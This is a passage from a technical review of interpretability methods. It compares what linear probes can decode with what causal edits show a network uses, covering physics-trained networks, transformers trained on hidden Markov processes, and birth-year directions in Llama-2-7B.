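4. Repeat for many pairs and calculate τ, the correlation between Δg and the difference in energy between donor and base (ΔE).

A τ near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and a τ near 0 means it doesn't. As controls, Liao and Cao repeated the test with a random direction and with a probe trained on shuffled energies, and τ was about 0 in both cases.

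The probe's R² was 1.00, but τ was −0.01. Liao and Cao then trained a new output layer on the same frozen activations to predict how far the pendulum swings before turning back, which depends only on its energy. With this new layer, the same edit gave a τ of +0.97. They conclude that the network represents energy, but that whether a model uses it depends on the training objective.

Liao and Cao found the same pattern in other systems, including an LC circuit (an electrical circuit in which charge oscillates), a wave, and Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters. The table shows some of their results.

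| System | Quantity | Probe's R² | τ, network's own prediction | τ, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| LC circuit | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Central force | angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Kepler orbit | angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.04 | +0.35 |
| Wave | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Poseidon-B | kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

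The R² of 0.99 for the wave is misleading. Liao and Cao report that it comes from a separate network trained on an energy target, and that a linear probe decodes energy with an R² of only 0.13 from the network trained to predict the wave's next state. Energy is barely linearly decodable from the next-state network, so the wave is not an example of a network ignoring a decodable quantity, and we learn little from overwriting the probe's direction.

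### Why energy is easy to read and easy to do without

The pendulum network has no need for energy. If the time step Δt is short, the next state is approximately

next θ = θ + ωΔt

next ω = ω − g sin θ Δt

and energy appears in neither line. The current state is a sufficient statistic for the next one, and energy is a function of that state, so it adds nothing. Liao and Cao acknowledge that this makes next-state prediction the worst case for finding an invariant in use. Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence of what a network might use instead. Their transformers seemed to predict a simple oscillator with a small table of coefficients that turns the current position and velocity into the next ones.

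The high R² is also expected. A hidden layer computes many nonlinear functions of θ and ω, and a linear probe can weight them to match the energy. In Garg's terms, there is no headroom, because the two inputs determine energy through a short formula and a floor calculated from them would also be 1. When Liao and Cao gave the pendulum network a bottleneck layer of only two numbers, the R² for energy dropped to about 0.003, although the layer still encoded the state. Energy doesn't change when θ or ω changes sign, so a weighted sum of the two can't track it.

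A probe can find energy in an untrained network. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) studied a model that predicts video of a pendulum. In six untrained copies, a search for conserved functions of the activations found functions whose correlation with energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. The correlation was about 0.97 in all three trained models. Since one untrained copy had already reached 0.91, the consistency across trained models is more telling than the high correlation.

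Training can also remove a quantity that a probe could read at the start. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on robot-arm recordings that included the force on the wrist. A probe on the untrained network read the current force with an R² of 0.91, because force was one of the inputs. After the network was trained to predict only future visual features, the probe's R² was below zero. When the network also had to predict force, the R² was 0.88.

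### What the reversal shows

The scores of −0.01 and +0.97 come from tests of two different computations on the same activations. The first test examined how the original network gets from its hidden layer to the next state, and the second examined how a newly attached head gets from that layer to the turning point. Liao and Cao argue that the jump must come from the objective, because the activations, the probe and the edit were identical in both tests. But the original network's objective never changed, and both results can be true without that network ever using energy.

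The new head is also very similar to a probe for energy. If it were exactly the linear energy probe, overwriting the component along the probe's direction would give it exactly the donor's reading, and τ would automatically equal the square root of R². The heads may be more complex, but we should still expect a high τ for a head trained on energy. A high τ confirms that the information is available to a new head.

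This matters in practice because people often reuse trained networks by replacing the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that image classifiers learn features of both the object and the background, and that the final layer can rely too heavily on the background. Retraining only that layer on images where the background doesn't predict the label reduces this reliance. So the same features can support different computations, and the results of testing one don't apply to another.

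Tan and colleagues showed how much a head's training objective affects its error. In a simulation, a robot finger pushed objects that looked identical but differed in mass, drag and stiffness. The researchers froze a trained network and fitted new heads to predict what a push would do. Heads trained to predict the network's future internal state had an error of 0.34, where 1 is the error from predicting no effect. Heads trained directly on the effect of the push had an error of 0.19 with the same network.

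To test whether the objective determines what a network uses, you have to train the whole network on different objectives. The two wave networks were trained on different objectives, and the R² for energy rose from 0.13 to 0.99. In a similar comparison by Tan and colleagues, networks that received touch signals but didn't have to predict them gave an R² of about 0 for an object's stiffness, while networks that also predicted touch gave 0.50. These results are good evidence that the objective affects what a probe can read, though neither comparison alone shows what the networks use.

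### How much a τ near zero can show

Liao and Cao's output measure could hide an effect. For the next-state test, Δg is the change in one output coordinate, and the same change in a pendulum's energy can raise or lower either coordinate. Suppose the pendulum passes its lowest point at ω = 2 and we raise its energy by 2.5. It should now be moving at ω = 3. If it passes at ω = −2, the same increase should give ω = −3, so the output falls by 1 instead of rising by 1. A network that applied the donor's energy perfectly would therefore score a τ of about 0 over swings in both directions.

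Liao and Cao say the edit moves the prediction no more than a random edit does, but their figures for this are slopes, which also cancel in this way. They could avoid the problem by calculating the energy of the predicted state and comparing it with the donor's.

The other difficulty is that a network may hold energy in several places. If the edit reaches only one, the others can keep the output unchanged. Liao and Cao acknowledge this and treat their positive scores as lower bounds, but the same reasoning applies to the near-zero scores, which they read as evidence that the network doesn't use the quantity.

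τ can be low even for the heads that only have to output energy, which we know compute energy or something equivalent. It was only +0.31 for the circuit's head. For the pendulum, τ peaked at +0.70 with 16 hidden units and fell to +0.19 with 64, although the probe's R² was 0.98 in both cases. A more conservative estimate for the pendulum head gave +0.17 instead of +0.97. For angular momentum, τ was +1.00 in one system and +0.35 in another, even though both follow the same inverse-square law. A τ near 0 is therefore weak evidence that another model ignores energy.

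Redundancy doesn't fully explain these low scores. If later layers averaged ten copies of the energy, overwriting one would have a tenth of the effect of overwriting all ten, but τ would still be 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. For τ to fall, later layers have to combine the copies in a more complicated way, for instance by giving less weight to a copy that differs from the rest.

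Language models have similar problems. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. Many later components constantly counteracted those neurons, and did so less when the team weakened them. Removing an important neuron can therefore change the output less than expected, even if the model holds no second copy of its signal. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that deleting a single feature rarely changed behaviour the researchers already knew was tied to it. They preferred to add signal along the feature's direction, which works even when other features carry the same behaviour.

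In one control for the pendulum, Liao and Cao overwrote 5 and 16 directions at once. The slopes were still no larger than for random directions, which makes redundancy a less likely explanation. Redundancy is a greater concern for Poseidon-B because it is a U-Net, a design in which extra connections carry information from early layers directly to late ones. Liao and Cao edited its deepest layer, so information about the flow could still reach the output through those connections.

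A failed edit is hard to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers to infer the slope w in y = wx from examples and then tried to overwrite w. The edit fully worked in 4 networks, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. Some of the edits may have failed because the network doesn't use w. Given one example (x₁, y₁) and a new input x₂, a network can calculate the slope y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂, or it can get the same answer without the slope by calculating x₂/x₁ and multiplying by y₁.

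### The rule about the output, and the case of momentum

Liao and Cao propose that overwriting an invariant will change a next-state prediction if the invariant is approximately a weighted sum of the output coordinates, plus a constant. Under their rule, the edit will have no effect if the invariant is a curved function of those coordinates with no linear part, as energy is for the pendulum.

Linear momentum is Liao and Cao's example of the first kind. For two bodies of equal mass joined by a spring, it is proportional to the sum of their velocities, and the network outputs both velocities. The paper reports a strongly negative τ, giving it as −1.02 in most places, which is impossible for a correlation, and as −0.69 in another. Liao and Cao call this a confound rather than evidence of use, because a direction that encodes momentum is bound to overlap with the directions that set the output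 velocities. The negative sign supports their caution, since a network that used momentum properly should predict higher velocities when given a higher momentum.

The rule may reflect the measure more than the network. The effects of a curved function with no linear part cancel when you correlate them with a single coordinate, as in the example of the two swings. Liao and Cao come close to saying this when they write that the test measures "how much the invariant already leaks into the output coordinates".

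The rule also depends on distance from the output. In Poseidon-B, the total horizontal velocity is a weighted sum of the outputs, so, by the rule, overwriting it should have an effect. Doing so in the deepest layer gave a τ of only +0.06, compared with +0.36 in a layer near the output. Liao and Cao attribute the difference to the layers in between, which break the simple relation. The rule therefore applies only if few nonlinear steps remain before the output.

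In what they consider their cleanest test, they kept the spring system but replaced the output with asinh(P), where P is the momentum and asinh is a function that flattens out for large values. The result went from negative to +0.60, and they attribute this change to the output's algebra alone. But the original output was the next state of both bodies, while the new one is a single number that depends only on P. Their summary table also lists a τ of +1.00 for momentum under an objective that rewards it directly, so the curve in asinh can't be what made the difference. The result more likely changed because the new output depends on momentum.

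### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Liao and Cao claim that their test predicts which models will fail on unfamiliar data. They tested twelve models trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe decoded the relevant quantity from all of them with an R² of 1.00. For each model, they subtracted the τ for its own output from the τ for an objective that rewards the quantity. This difference correlated at +0.97 with accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer worked.

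The twelve models form two groups of six, one with a gap of about −0.13 and accuracy of 0.14, and the other with a gap of about +0.66 and accuracy of 1.00. With groups this far apart, the correlation will be close to 1 regardless of variation within each group, so it amounts to a single comparison between models that relied on the shortcut and models that didn't. Any other measure that separates the groups this clearly would correlate with accuracy about as strongly. The paper also gives little detail about the task, and it interprets the gap inconsistently. Its advice to other researchers treats a large gap as a sign that a model represents a quantity without using it, but here the models with the large gap are the ones that use it.

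The result shows that a model can have a perfect probe score and still fail completely on new data. The work on retraining last layers supports this, because it shows that a classifier can contain the right features and still rely on the wrong ones.

### When a probe reads an invariant

These results cast doubt on claims such as Song and colleagues' about Qwen3. They ranked the entries of the model's activations by correlation with energy and found that the most correlated groups also had the most influence on the forecast, as estimated from gradients. However, energy is constant along each path, so the 20 successful forecasts they analysed provide only about 20 different energies. Among thousands of entries, some will match 20 numbers closely by chance. Energy also depends on the masses, the stiffness of the springs and the size of the motion, which all affect the forecast directly, so an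 influential entry could encode any of these instead.

A correlation can also fail to single out one feature. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, split the activations of Walrus, a fluid model with 1.3 billion parameters, into 22,528 features. They compared each feature with enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling. The best match had a correlation of 0.85, but about 10% of the features, or more than 2,000, correlated with enstrophy more strongly than expected by chance.

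Editing activations along physical directions does work in some models. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), researchers pushed the activations of three video generators along a probe's "rightward" direction, and balls that would have rolled left rolled right. *Physics Steering* (2025) reports that subtracting a direction for vortices from a fluid model's activations gradually smoothed the vortices out of its simulated flow. In both cases, the researchers knew what output a successful edit should produce. Energy is harder to test this way because many next states share the same energy, and researchers have to decide which one the edited network should predict.

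Bao avoided that problem by looking at longer predictions. When the trained video models ran for 50 steps without seeing new frames, their energy-like quantity drifted. Bao pushed it back towards its starting value at every step, which reduced the prediction error by 2.9 to 3.5%, while random constraints usually made the error much larger. In one of the three models, though, some random constraints helped more than the energy correction did. The improvement suggests that the drift contributes to the error. It doesn't show that the network uses the energy, because Bao applied the correction from outside the network.

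Another test is to change the physical quantity itself and see whether the predictions change correctly. Tan and colleagues did this with drag, which slows a gliding object. In one network, a linear probe read drag much less accurately than the inputs allowed, yet the predicted glides shortened with increasing drag at almost exactly the right rate. In another network, trained with extra targets that made drag easier to read, the probe was nearly perfect, but the network predicted longer glides for objects with more drag.

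## Hidden Markov processes: more than one correct set of states

Choosing a ground-truth variable can be hard even for a researcher who wrote the program that generates a network's training data and knows every quantity in it. Programs with different internal states can produce exactly the same data, and the network receives only the data. Hidden Markov models are useful for studying this problem because we can calculate exactly what information a perfect predictor needs.

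### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of tokens while moving between a fixed set of states. At each step it outputs a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. We can call its three states Zero, One and Random, after the digit that comes next. Suppose you join at an unknown point and the first digit you get is 0. It could be the fixed 0 or a random digit that happened to be 0, and you can't tell which. You can still work out how probable each state is:

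1. Before any digit, each state has probability 1/3.
2. Multiply by the probability that each state outputs a 0, which is 1 for Zero, 0 for One and 1/2 for Random. This gives 1/3, 0 and 1/6.
3. Divide by the total, 1/2, to get 2/3, 0 and 1/3.
4. Move each state forward. Zero leads to One, and Random leads to Zero, so the process is now in One with probability 2/3 and in Zero with probability 1/3.

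This list of probabilities is the belief state. In general, let b be the current belief and let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i outputs token x and leads to state j. The new belief is

b′ = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

Future tokens depend on the past only through the current hidden state, so the belief is a sufficient statistic for predicting them. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for every continuation.

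The next-token probabilities alone are not enough to predict later digits. After 01, the process must be in Random. After 10, it is equally likely to be in Zero or One. In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A predictor that merged these two beliefs would do worse one step later.

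The hidden state itself is a poor target for a probe. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state processes whose tokens revealed the state clearly, moderately or barely. Probes identified the correct state 55.1%, 51.2% and 37.0% of the time. The best possible guesses from the exact belief are right 55.7%, 51.7% and 38.0% of the time, so the probes were within about one percentage point of the maximum.

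### Mess3 and the triangle of beliefs

Much of the work on beliefs in transformers uses the Mess3 process, which has three states and three tokens, a, b and c, one for each state. In the usual version, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then outputs the token that matches its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

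If the observer starts from equal probabilities and sees the letter a, its belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a b follows, the belief becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The observer now favours state 2 but still gives state 1 a good deal of probability, because the b might have been a stray letter. No sequence makes the observer certain, and different histories lead to infinitely many beliefs. Plotted in a triangle with one corner per state, these beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

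Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear probe from its 64-entry final activations to the exact beliefs. The probe's readings reproduced the fractal. The finding that transformers encode belief states linearly comes from this experiment. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a probe fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the readings collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so fitting a probe to these beliefs isn't enough by itself to produce the fractal.

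Mess3 is an easy case, though, because its next-token probabilities determine the belief. From the numbers above, the probability of each letter is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in that letter's state. Any network that predicts well must therefore have something equivalent to the belief near its output. It need not be in linear form, because the output layer works with logarithms of probabilities.

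Shai and colleagues' other process outputs two random bits, then a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. A linear probe could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the final one, but it could from all the layers combined. The distances between the probe's readings matched the distances between true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The network evidently keeps distinctions that matter only for later tokens, and a researcher who probed only the final layer would have missed them.

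Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so even a perfect network could fail this probe. They did not test whether their trained networks use the beliefs, but Emneby and colleagues later addressed that question for Mess3.

### Splitting a state

We can also write the Mess3 program with four states by replacing state 1 with two copies, 1a and 1b. The process enters 1a when it comes from state 2 and 1b when it comes from state 3, and it stays in that copy until it moves to state 2 or 3. Both copies output the same letters with the same probabilities, and both lead to states 2 and 3 equally often. The new program therefore generates the same sequences as the old one, with exactly the same probabilities.

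The exact belief now has four entries. Here it is after two histories that differ only in their first letter:

| Tokens so far | 1a | 1b | 2 | 3 | 1a minus 1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b a a a a | 0.671 | 0.318 | 0.0057 | 0.0055 | +0.352 |
| c a a a a | 0.318 | 0.671 | 0.0055 | 0.0057 | −0.352 |

The difference between the copies changes from +0.352 to −0.352, but the next-token probabilities change by only about 0.0002. A perfect predictor needs the sum of the two entries but not their difference, so a probe for the difference may fail. The ceiling wouldn't explain that failure, because the tokens determine the difference exactly. The failure would come from the choice of a variable that has no effect on the future, not from a fault in the probe or the network. The probe might also succeed, for instance if the network happens to keep a record of older tokens.

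Every hidden Markov model has infinitely many equivalents like this. According to *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources*, Blackwell and Koopmans posed the problem of identifying a hidden process from its output in the late 1950s. It took almost 40 years to solve, and the proof that minimal representations exist came a few years later.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, explain how to reach a minimal description by removing every distinction between beliefs that doesn't affect the prediction of any future sequence. The result is unique up to a linear transformation, so anything a linear probe can read from one version, a linear probe can also read from the others. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) reports an example in which a representation shrank from eight states to the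 minimal four. The information it held about the past fell from 1.74 to 1.34, with no loss of predictive information.

A network can also hold all the relevant information in a form that doesn't match a linear probe's target. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token. A belief about each process varies in two dimensions, so tracking the five beliefs separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of states jointly takes 242. Because the processes are independent, each description determines the other, but the joint probabilities are products of the separate ones.

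About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformers' activations, whereas the joint description would have needed 135. If the activations held only the separate beliefs, a linear probe for the joint belief would miss most of it, just as linear probes in Othello missed disc colour, which is the product of owner and turn.

The transformers tended to represent beliefs about the five processes separately, even when this made their predictions less accurate. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, these beliefs became correlated, and the 10-dimensional description lost information. The networks still adopted that description within hundreds of training steps. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions, but with 20% noise they stayed close to the 10-dimensional description.

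### Processes with no finite set of states

Some processes have no correct finite set of hidden states at all. Riechers and colleagues constructed one, called Bloch Walk, that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. Yet you can predict it perfectly with two numbers, u and v. With the settings they used, the probabilities of its four tokens are

0.25 + 0.069v, 0.25 − 0.069v, 0.25 + 0.069u, 0.25 − 0.069u

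After each token, you update u and v with the same rule as before, multiplying by a table for that token and rescaling. When u = v = 0, all four tokens are equally likely. If the first token appears from that starting point, v rises to 0.27 and u stays at 0. If the third token appears next, u rises to 0.27 and v falls to −0.26.

Unlike those of a hidden Markov model, these tables contain negative numbers, so their entries can't be probabilities of moving between states. The predicted token probabilities are still never negative, as long as the point (u, v) stays inside a circle of radius 1. The beliefs of a hidden Markov model lie in a triangle or a similar shape with finitely many corners, one per state, whereas a circle has no corners and all points on its edge are equally extreme.

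Riechers and colleagues call this description "quantum" because the same equations describe the smallest unit of quantum memory, but the networks run on ordinary computers and the data are ordinary sequences of tokens. The networks can use such a description because their activations don't have to be probabilities. The team also used a "post-quantum" process, called Moon, that no finite quantum system can generate but that still has a simple low-dimensional description. They argue that ordinary networks can't replace quantum computers, because the number of neurons required grows exponentially with the size of the quantum memory.

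They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on these processes, then fitted linear maps from the activations to two targets, the exact low-dimensional description and the belief of a finite classical approximation whose states are the last three tokens (64 states for Bloch Walk). They checked whether pairs of histories with similar target values also had similar fitted values. For transformers and LSTMs, the R² was 0.99 to 1.00 for the exact descriptions. For the approximations, it was 0.42 to 0.56 on Bloch Walk and 0.36 on Moon. Networks with random weights fitted the exact descriptions poorly.

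This is good evidence that the networks don't organise their activations around the last three tokens, but weaker evidence against finite classical descriptions in general. Once three tokens have appeared, the approximation assigns all probability to a single state, so it represents any two histories as either identical or completely different. An approximation with fewer, broader states might have fitted better.

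The near-perfect fit for Bloch Walk is also less surprising than it sounds, because u and v are weighted sums of the next-token probabilities. Those probabilities stay between about 0.18 and 0.32, a range over which even the logarithm is nearly linear. A network that predicts Bloch Walk accurately will therefore almost inevitably encode u and v almost linearly near its output. Riechers and colleagues tested another quantum process that avoids this problem. It has only two tokens, so the next-token prediction is a single number, but the description of the process needs three. The fit was good there too. All of these results come from decoding, and the team did not edit the activations to test whether the predictions changed accordingly.

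### A different geometry halfway through

A variable can be correct for a network as a whole without being correct for every layer. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained single-layer transformers on versions of Mess3. Each transformer had an attention step followed by a small network that processed each position separately. The final activations formed the fractal of exact beliefs, but the activations between the two steps formed a different fractal.

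The exact update is hard for attention to carry out because it works through the tokens in order, and the effect of each token depends on the belief so far. Attention handles all earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the intermediate activations closely match

initial belief + sum over past tokens of (belief given that token alone − initial belief)

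Each token contributes a correction that doesn't depend on the other tokens. In Mess3, the correction from a token n places back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The attention weights decreased with distance at that rate and hardly depended on which tokens were in those places.

In the main example, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and outputs the matching letter with probability 0.6. The letter a alone gives a belief of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a correction of (+0.27, −0.13, −0.13) from equal probabilities. One step later, that correction has shrunk to 55% of its original size. For the sequence a b, adding the corrections gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), but the exact belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The second step of the network then converts the pattern of added corrections into the pattern of exact beliefs.

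A probe for the exact belief would therefore score lower between the steps than at the end. A better conclusion from that lower score is that the layer represents the summed corrections well, rather than that it represents beliefs badly. The match is close when the matching letter has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and gets gradually worse outside that range.

The formula also predicts when the network will perform poorly. If x is more than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's correction must switch sign with every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head shouldn't be able to do this. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head did predict worse in this case, and that a second head fixed this by supplying the negative contributions. This is stronger evidence for their account than the match between the two fractals, because it concerns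 the network's performance and not just what a probe can read.

### Untrained networks and short histories

If much of the belief is a weighted sum of recent tokens, a probe might find it even in an untrained transformer. X tested this by fitting the same linear probe to three sources: the trained transformers, transformers with the same architecture but random weights, and a plain record of the last four tokens. The table gives the probe's errors for beliefs, where 0 is perfect. It also gives errors from a second test, which sorted the activations into four clusters, treated the clusters as states and compared the frequencies of transitions between them with the true transition probabilities.

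| Tokens reveal the state | Belief, trained | Belief, untrained | Belief, four tokens | Transitions, trained | Transitions, untrained | Transitions, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 | 0.114 | 0.120 | 1.032 |
| moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.964 |
| barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.779 |

Training barely changed how well a probe could read the belief, and the four tokens predicted the belief better than either network did. The probe's R² for the trained networks was 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777, which many researchers would take as evidence of learned beliefs.

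On the transition test, the four-token record does much worse than random labels, which score about 0.36, even though it is the best source for decoding beliefs. A probe can weight the tokens in whatever way best recovers the belief, but clustering depends on how the data are already arranged, and a list of recent tokens isn't arranged by belief. Training clearly helped only in the moderate case.

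X's result seems to conflict with the poor fits that Riechers and colleagues got from networks with random weights. The processes differ in how far back the useful information goes. If no new tokens arrived, the slowest-fading difference between two beliefs would shrink to about 17% of its size after four steps in X's process, compared with 52% in Mess3. A short history therefore captures more of the belief in X's process than it does in Mess3.

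X's networks also had less training. X used 1,200 sequences and stopped training once the prediction loss was within 0.02 nats of the best possible value. In the hardest case, X's published probabilities imply that predicting from the exact hidden state would lower the loss by only about 0.019 nats compared with predicting from token frequencies alone. A network that ignored the history would therefore have met the stopping threshold, so we can't conclude much about trained networks from that row.

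X also swapped activations between sequences. Swapping in an activation from a different cluster changed the output much more than swapping in one from the same cluster, except in the hardest case. But X swapped whole activations and, judging by the layer's label, swapped them after the last layer, where a swap replaces one prediction with the other. The test therefore shows that activations in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, but not which variable produced those predictions.

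Controls also matter in more natural text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while nudging its activations along one of eight directions. The active direction could move only between neighbours on a ring. A probe on a transformer trained on this text read the belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. But a probe on another transformer, trained on a version in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the original text. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the eight directions in recent text, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect knowledge of the ring.

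Some networks may rely on a short history instead of the exact belief. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state process and found that it predicts from a weighted sum of recent tokens. Its output weights almost exactly matched the best such predictor for a window of eight tokens. In the pretrained language model Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe could read the exact belief almost perfectly, but when the hidden states changed slowly, replacing activations in the earliest layers failed to steer the output.

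In later layers the replacements worked, and a variable based on the last four tokens had a stronger effect than the two alternatives Dai and colleagues compared it with. They conclude that language models approximate the belief from a limited window of tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the window, because its variable is the next-token prediction based on those four tokens, which is already close to the model's output.

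## Belief states and birth years: when the fitting of the probe is at fault

A linear probe can read the Mess3 beliefs almost perfectly from Shai and colleagues' transformer and still be useless for changing what the network predicts. Emneby and colleagues showed this with a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the standard linear regression method. They then fitted a slightly different probe to the same activations and beliefs, and it steered the predictions well. The network and the chosen variable didn't change, so the difference must come from how they fitted the probe. They found a similar pattern for birth years in Llama-2-7B, but there even the better probe removes only about half of the error, and the cause of the rest is less clear.

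### Two networks and two kinds of edit

For Mess3, the three-state process whose belief states form a fractal, Emneby and colleagues reused the trained four-layer transformer. They ran it on all 9,840 possible sequences of one to eight tokens, calculated the exact belief state after each, and saved the last token's activation at the end of the network. They weighted each sequence by its probability, so there is no sampling error.

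To edit a belief, they made the smallest change to the activation that shifts the probe's reading by the desired amount. For a probe that predicts a single number using weights w, raising the reading by δ means adding δw/|w|² to the activation. They started from three beliefs, one near each corner of the triangle, and steered towards 496 targets spread evenly across it. The intervention loss compares the network's next-token probabilities after the edit with those implied by the target belief.

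For Llama-2-7B, they took people born between 1900 and 1999 from the Wikidata records that Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They wrote 8,000 prompts, each a name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next token is the digit for the decade. They averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade between 0 and 9. The probes read the activation at the last token of the name in layer 8, where edits worked best.

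The edit was an interchange intervention along one direction. If the model uses that direction for birth years, swapping in the value from a source person born in the 1980s should move the expected decade for a base person born in the 1920s from about 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade after the edit and the source's true decade.

### Least squares, ridge regression and DAS

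Emneby and colleagues compared three ways of finding a direction. Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared decoding error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. They fitted ridge probes with about a dozen values of λ and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. DAS adjusts the direction to lower the intervention loss directly, without using decoding error, so they used it as a causal reference.

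| Testbed | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.0210 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
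| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe loss is the mean squared decoding error. A Mess3 belief varies in two dimensions, so each method finds a plane for Mess3. The angle is the larger of the two angles between these planes.

On Mess3, the ridge probe decodes about 42 times worse than least squares but steers about 110 times better. On Llama, steering with the least-squares direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as making no edit. The best direction for steering Llama is the worst of the three for decoding. Birth years were rescaled to have a variance of 1, so the DAS direction's probe loss of 0.689 means it accounts for only 31% of their variation.

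The agreement between ridge regression and DAS is informative because the two methods have different objectives. Emneby and colleagues fitted every ridge probe to decode, and used the edits only to choose among a dozen probes they had already fitted. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to 90° apart, so a ridge direction within 26° of the DAS direction is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

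### Why least squares favours quiet directions

We can describe each activation by its principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which its coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. The best weight for each component then doesn't depend on the others, so we can work it out separately. Let z_j be prompt j's coordinate along one component and f_j the birth year, both shifted to have a mean of 0. Ridge regression picks the weight w that minimises

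Σ(w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j. Dividing both sides by the number of prompts, n, gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the birth year, and σ² is the variance of the coordinate. Least squares is the case λ = 0, so it divides by the variance alone.

A direction unrelated to birth years will still show some covariance with them in a finite sample. This covariance is typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the birth years. Dividing by σ² gives σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

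Suppose n = 8,000 and the birth years have a variance of 1. One direction is useful, with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the birth years. Another contains only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Noise | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 11.2 | 0.000009 |

Without the penalty, the probe gives the noise direction 45 times the weight of the useful one, so it points almost 89° away from the useful direction. An interchange along the probe's direction then copies about 0.05% of the difference between two people's useful coordinates. With the penalty, the interchange copies practically all of that difference.

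The noise hardly affects the probe's predictions, though. A weight of 11.2 on a coordinate that varies by 0.001 typically changes the reading by 0.011, while the useful direction changes it by 0.5. You therefore can't tell from the probe's score that its direction is almost entirely noise.

The Llama activations fit this account. Emneby and colleagues found that 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. When they swapped components one at a time, those with the largest least-squares weights had little effect on the output. Such components could still have an effect in combination, so they also used DAS to search among the 100 with the largest weights, and found nothing that changed the output.

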